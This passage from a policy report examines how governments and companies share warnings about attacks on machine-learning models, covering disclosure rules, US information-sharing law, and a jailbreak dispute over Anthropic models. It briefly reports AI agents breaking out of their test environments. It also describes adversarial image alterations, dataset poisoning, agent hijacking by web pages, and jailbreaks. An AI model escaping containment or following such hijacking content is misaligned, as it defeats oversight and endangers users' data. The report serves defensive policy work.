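The definition does not mention patches, so a weakness can qualify even if nobody can patch it. But when the board decides whether to disclose a weakness, it has to consider how likely an effective patch is. Lohn and Hoffman quote the government's "expectation" that vendors will patch the flaws it discloses. They also describe a competition to make image classifiers resistant to small alterations. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more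 than half the time. An agency that wanted to keep such an attack secret could argue that disclosure would help nobody.

British policy goes further. According to Lohn and Hoffman, the British government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would not make the software secure. Applied to machine learning, this policy could exempt a very large number of models from disclosure. Some companies seem to take a similar view of their own products, judging by the quotation in the title of a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026).

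Users can take precautions that the vendor can't, which is the best answer to this argument. Lohn and Hoffman want governments to inform users directly, so that they can add a second sensor, check the inputs or stop using the model for risky decisions. A consulate that heard about an unpatchable weakness in its face-matching model could have an officer do the matching until it found a replacement. The equities process would serve foreign ministries better if the board considered both whether the vendor could release a patch and whether users could protect themselves.

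The process may have to change anyway. Healey and Daniel argue that AI will find too many software flaws for it to handle. Gold Eagle faces a similar influx from outside the government. A board that meets monthly is unlikely to welcome a new category of cases that take longer to test.

### Does sharing arm attackers?

Sharing details of attacks widely could help attackers as well as defenders. The best recent figures are for ordinary software and come from Google's threat intelligence group, as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access products, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication. Five more groups were using it within seven days.

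Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The number that attackers used before the vendor knew of them rose from about eight a month in 2025 to about 11 in 2026. The rest, first used after disclosure, rose from roughly 2.6 a month to 6.6. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public descriptions into working attacks more quickly.

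However, attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Monthly disclosures also doubled between January and August, which could account for much of the rise. Disclosure usually came with a patch, which protected those who installed it promptly. A published weakness in a model may have no patch, which would make publication more dangerous than these figures imply. But an attack that works on only one version of a model may be less useful to criminals than a flaw in a widely used program. Google's figures don't show which effect is larger.

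Supporters of openness reply that attackers already have the methods. To test this, Lohn's team took a photograph of a building at Georgetown University that a common image classifier labeled a castle with 85.8% confidence. They used published techniques to alter the photograph so slightly that people would struggle to notice. The classifier then labeled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The team wrote many versions of the attack in an afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code and a running time of about a second. Keeping such methods secret would mainly withhold them from defenders who had not read the research.

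Lohn's team, however, had an exact copy of the classifier. Lohn compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of the same type. Public code gives an attacker the method but not the ministry's model, its version number or a trigger that someone has already planted in it, so keeping those details secret still protects the ministry.

Agencies and laboratories can share general methods, detectors and advice widely. Musser and colleagues support this by calling for public funding of open-source security tools, and allied guidance already shares some of this material. Information that links an attack to a particular system should go to fewer people. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) proposed confidential reporting of weaknesses in models, including the altered inputs themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak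 Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* similarly recommends reporting jailbreaks to the developer and policymakers first, and to the public once it is safe.

Deciding who should receive an attack is hardest when it works on many models. The British and American testing institutes have Gray Swan's full set of attacks, but a foreign ministry in another country might be running a vulnerable agent and have no way to check. The institutes could offer to test the ministry's agent and report whether it is vulnerable, without sharing the attacks.

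## What do law, staffing and trust prevent, and what does past experience show?

Warnings may go unshared for reasons other than secrecy. A company that finds an attack on its model may fear a lawsuit, a laboratory may have promised a supplier confidentiality, and an official may be embarrassed that a system failed. Of these obstacles, American law most directly addresses companies' fear of lawsuits, through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The agency CISA has the same initials as the Act but operates under a separate 2018 law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

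### What the 2015 Act covers

Under the Act, companies may voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with each other. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the protections they get in return, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information, and precedence over state laws. The Act also protects some monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA.

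An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the "security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity" of a system or the information in it. An action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence is not a cybersecurity threat.

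Congress wrote these definitions for ordinary computer attacks. The table applies their wording to attacks on models, but a court might read some definitions differently.

| What the company has found | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into its server and altered training pictures | Yes | The attack harmed the integrity of stored information |
| Someone bought expired web addresses and changed the pictures that a public dataset lists there | Probably | The attacker may own the addresses but aims to corrupt other people's systems |
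| A web page hijacks an agent and makes it email files to a stranger | Yes | The attack harms confidentiality |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files | Yes | The attack harms confidentiality |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | The user may only have broken consumer terms, and no information system need come to harm |
| A rival copies a model by asking it many questions | Unclear | It depends on the contract, and on whether the model's behaviour counts as confidential information |

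There is a stronger case for treating a poisoned dataset as an indicator under the Act than there is for many jailbreaks. Even so, the company should share only what is "necessary" to identify the poison, such as the altered web addresses, and sharing the whole dataset might go too far. Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends more on its consequence than its technique. The same wording could be an indicator if it exposes a customer's files but not if it produces a forbidden essay. A cautious lawyer who has to decide quickly may advise the company to say nothing.

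### Lapses and extensions

The Act had a ten-year limit and has lapsed twice since reaching it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The Act lapsed as a government shutdown began |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | It lapsed again, for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it to 30 September, with effect from the original expiry date |
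| September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December |

The first lapse lasted six weeks but seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, which it did retroactively, but they could not be sure it would. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) argues that repeated short renewals make long-term planning difficult. Industry associations warned Congress that another lapse would put Gold Eagle at risk.

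Most of the opposition to a longer renewal comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035. Section 1706 of that bill would also add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A definition alone would not settle whether a jailbreak is an indicator. In July the Senate voted 50–46 in favour of starting debate on its own defence bill, but it needed 60 votes to proceed.

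Congress had still not resolved the December expiry at the start of that month. It had until 11 December to fund the government and had not agreed on spending levels, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. All three earlier extensions were part of spending laws, so another stopgap spending law would be the most likely way to extend the Act.

### Agencies do not need the Act to warn each other

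The Act's legal protections affect what companies tell the government. If it expired, Sandia could still warn the State Department about a backdoor, and NSA could still send Sandia a report. Those exchanges depend on classification, originator control, privacy rules and agreements between the offices. Expiry would affect them only indirectly, by leaving agencies with less information from companies to pass on.

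The Act requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing indicators among themselves, and auditors have generally found these adequate. The Energy Department's inspector general concluded in *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) that the department had done what the Act required in 2023 and 2024. An earlier joint audit, covered by CyberScoop, found the agencies' procedures "sufficient" but identified policy and technical barriers to rapid sharing. Giving people the time, tools and permission to use the existing procedures may therefore achieve more than writing better ones.

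### Contractors, project money and company secrets

Companies, universities and non-profit groups run the ten laboratories in TRAINS under contracts with the Energy Department, and employ the scientists who work there. A scientist who finds an attack may need permission from the federal office that paid for the work, and sometimes from the company that supplied the model, before telling anyone else.

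Confidentiality agreements are the harder problem. Suppose a supplier lends a laboratory its face-matching model for joint research, and the laboratory discovers a backdoor. The agreement may forbid the laboratory from telling a consulate that uses the same model. American law allows laboratories to protect commercially valuable results of such research for up to five years, by which time the consulate would probably have replaced the model. The 2015 Act does not override these contracts. Before accepting the model, the laboratory could ask for an exception that lets it, for example, give other government users the model's name, its version and a precaution after two days' notice to the supplier.

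Export controls can make sharing riskier when a finding concerns weapons. Hersman, who proposed the AI threat fusion centre, warns that passing on controlled findings can bring civil or criminal penalties, so staying silent may be safer. A laboratory that wanted to send an ally a jailbreak and the chemical weapons advice it produced would need legal clearance. It could often leave out the advice and send only the model's version and the success rate.

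Laboratories also pay for most work project by project. If NSA asked a laboratory to test an attack, the work might take two scientists two weeks and cost about $24,000, assuming $300,000 a year for each scientist, including overheads. The scientists would need a project to charge this to, and an agreement between NSA and the laboratory could take longer than the test. An annual reserve of $500,000 would pay for about 20 such tests without a new agreement each time.

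The Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, may also be unsure who should handle a report. Its inspector general found in December 2025 that the department had no overall framework for AI and cybersecurity and needed clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk. A warning about a poisoned model could reasonably go to the intelligence office, the cybersecurity office or the people who run the department's AI programmes.

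### Staff, clearances and embarrassment

CISA would have fewer people to handle such warnings if Congress accepted the president's 2026 budget request, which proposed reducing the agency from 3,732 funded positions to 2,649, a cut of 29%. Funded positions include vacancies, so these figures don't show how many employees left. They also don't show how many of the posts to be cut involved AI, but an understaffed agency is less likely to assign someone to study attacks on models.

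A shortage of people with both a clearance and machine learning skills could be more serious. Hersman expects the number of cleared company staff to remain small because clearances take so long and go only to US citizens. But CISA officials told auditors that the private sector had enough cleared people. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports 1,819 such clearances active in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024. The two views may be compatible, because most of these people presumably defend ordinary networks. If 2% of them could test a model for a backdoor, there would be about 40 for all of the country's critical infrastructure.

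Clearances also run out. CISA granted 396 in 2024, but the total rose by only 172, which suggests that about 220 ended. A liaison would have to recruit cleared specialists and regularly replace them.

Sarah Nur, the Treasury's chief information security officer, said federal agencies had kept incident data to themselves out of "embarrassment" and fear for their reputation, according to MeriTalk. She wants each agency to expect at least two or three incidents a year, so that reporting one becomes normal. Her account is valuable because she had little to gain from it, but it does not show how common the practice was.

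The State Department has avoided this problem for phishing, meaning fraudulent emails designed to steal passwords or install malicious software. Every phishing email that its staff report now goes to CISA within minutes, said Gharun Lacy of the department's Diplomatic Security Service, at the same event as Nur, so nobody has to decide each time whether to admit that the department was a target. The same approach could work for web pages designed to hijack an agent, because software can save and forward the text. It would work less well for a visa model that accepted a false photograph, because someone would first have to realise that the match was wrong.

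Companies have similar reasons to delay. OpenAI and other developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, but they often did so weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the cases. On 12 November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. Legal protection would not remove the fear of bad publicity, but allowing anonymous reports might.

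### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), its free service for exchanging details of cyber threats, since 2016. Inspectors general have audited it repeatedly, so it provides the best long record of the American government's attempts to exchange such information on a large scale. The table gives DHS OIG's figures, which count defensive measures together with indicators.

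| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not reported |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The collapse in 2022 happened largely because one federal agency, which had shared about nine million indicators, stopped over "unspecified security concerns", according to The Record. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, up roughly 40% from 2023 instead of nearly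 tenfold. The total adds the collections together, so it probably counts many indicators twice.

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The auditors blamed CISA for not doing enough to recruit and keep them. That plausibly explains the loss of companies, but it does not fully explain why the number of federal participants fell by 31 in a single year. CISA's officials said some federal bodies were reluctant because they lacked money, staff or software that could handle the latest version of the STIX format. Some would share only with other federal bodies, and some did not want to spend time preparing their information for outsiders or thought they had nothing unique to offer.

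The volume of shared indicators was also a poor guide to their usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when volume was growing fast. Participants later told CISA that they could handle the number of indicators but struggled to pick out those relevant to their sector. CISA has since added a score that participants can use to filter what they receive.

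In the latest review, the auditors approached 135 participants. Only 10 replied, none of them a federal body. Those 10 found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to respond. The service costs about $1 million a month, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024.

CISA's attempt to share classified indicators was less successful. In 2023 it gave 2,315 of them to a small number of infrastructure companies. It then stopped because it concluded that the technology and staff cost more than any "assumed successes" justified. A classified network for sharing reports of attacks on models could have the same problem, though an agency might value one report about a poisoned dataset more than thousands of suspicious internet addresses.

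The best example of success is the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telephone networks. Companies, the FBI and other agencies cooperated more closely than an automatic feed would require, containing the intruders at home and sharing information with 80 other countries. Wiley Rein credits the 2015 Act with helping them respond, but the firm favours renewing the Act, and nobody can know how well the response would have gone without it. Work on a suspect model similarly requires people from several bodies to compare evidence and then warn partners abroad.

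The lessons from AIS apply only partly to attacks on models. AIS mostly carries details that software can match automatically, while a report of a backdoor is useless until someone runs a test. A liaison on attacks against models would therefore handle far fewer reports, and each would take more work. Reluctance to prepare information for outsiders could be an even bigger problem than it was for AIS.

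Dependence on one supplier would probably be just as dangerous. If a liaison received 60 reports a year and 50 came from NSA, a decision at NSA could almost close it. The members could reduce this risk by paying laboratories to contribute regularly. They should also record the exact model in every report, so that a consulate sees only reports about models it uses. They should judge the liaison by how often a report led someone to test, repair or switch off a model.

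### The dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026. The episode shows how distrust can turn a technical question into a confrontation. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities, letting selected defenders use it through Project Glasswing.

If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, it worked for only a small range of requests, and withdrawing both models from everyone was excessive.

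The government's case is harder to assess, because Hersman's account describes what the government did but not its evidence. Officials may have reasoned that even a narrow way past the safeguards was unacceptable on a model that could help people break into important systems. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that the administration had come to see defence against AI-enabled hacking as a national security priority, which supports this interpretation. Hersman, however, describes the government's use of its powers as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

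The two sides also had reasons to distrust each other. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic had quarrelled over a contract because the company wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. The president's voluntary scheme for examining new models before release was not due until August, so no agreed procedure existed when the jailbreak came to light.

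CAISI could have provided one. It had already worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to find weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, and both companies made improvements as a result, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). A shared test could have gone like this:

1. The government and the company agree on the exact version of the model and its safeguards.
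2. An independent tester draws 150 forbidden requests at random from a list that covers many subjects.
3. The tester tries the jailbreak ten times on each request.
4. Graders from both sides judge the answers separately and then discuss any disagreements.
5. The tester repeats the requests on models that anyone can already use, to find out whether this one gives an attacker anything extra.

The test would produce 1,500 answers. At two minutes per answer, five graders on each side could read them all in ten hours, so the whole process might take a few days. If the jailbreak failed on all 150 requests, both sides could be 95% confident that it worked on fewer than 2% of the requests on the list, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 5%. If it worked on 90 of the 150, Anthropic would have little basis for calling the jailbreak narrow.

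Fable and Mythos would need separate tests because their safeguards differed. The tester could then share the jailbreak's success rates with other agencies and allied ministries without sharing the jailbreak itself. A ministry that used Fable could have decided for itself whether to stop using it or keep it for harmless work, such as translating public notices.

Some of the disagreement would have remained. A jailbreak that worked on only three of the 150 requests would be narrow, but those three might concern attacks on power stations. An attacker could also repeat a request, and one that succeeded 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The government and the company would therefore have to agree beforehand which results justify a warning, which justify tighter safeguards and which justify withdrawing a model.
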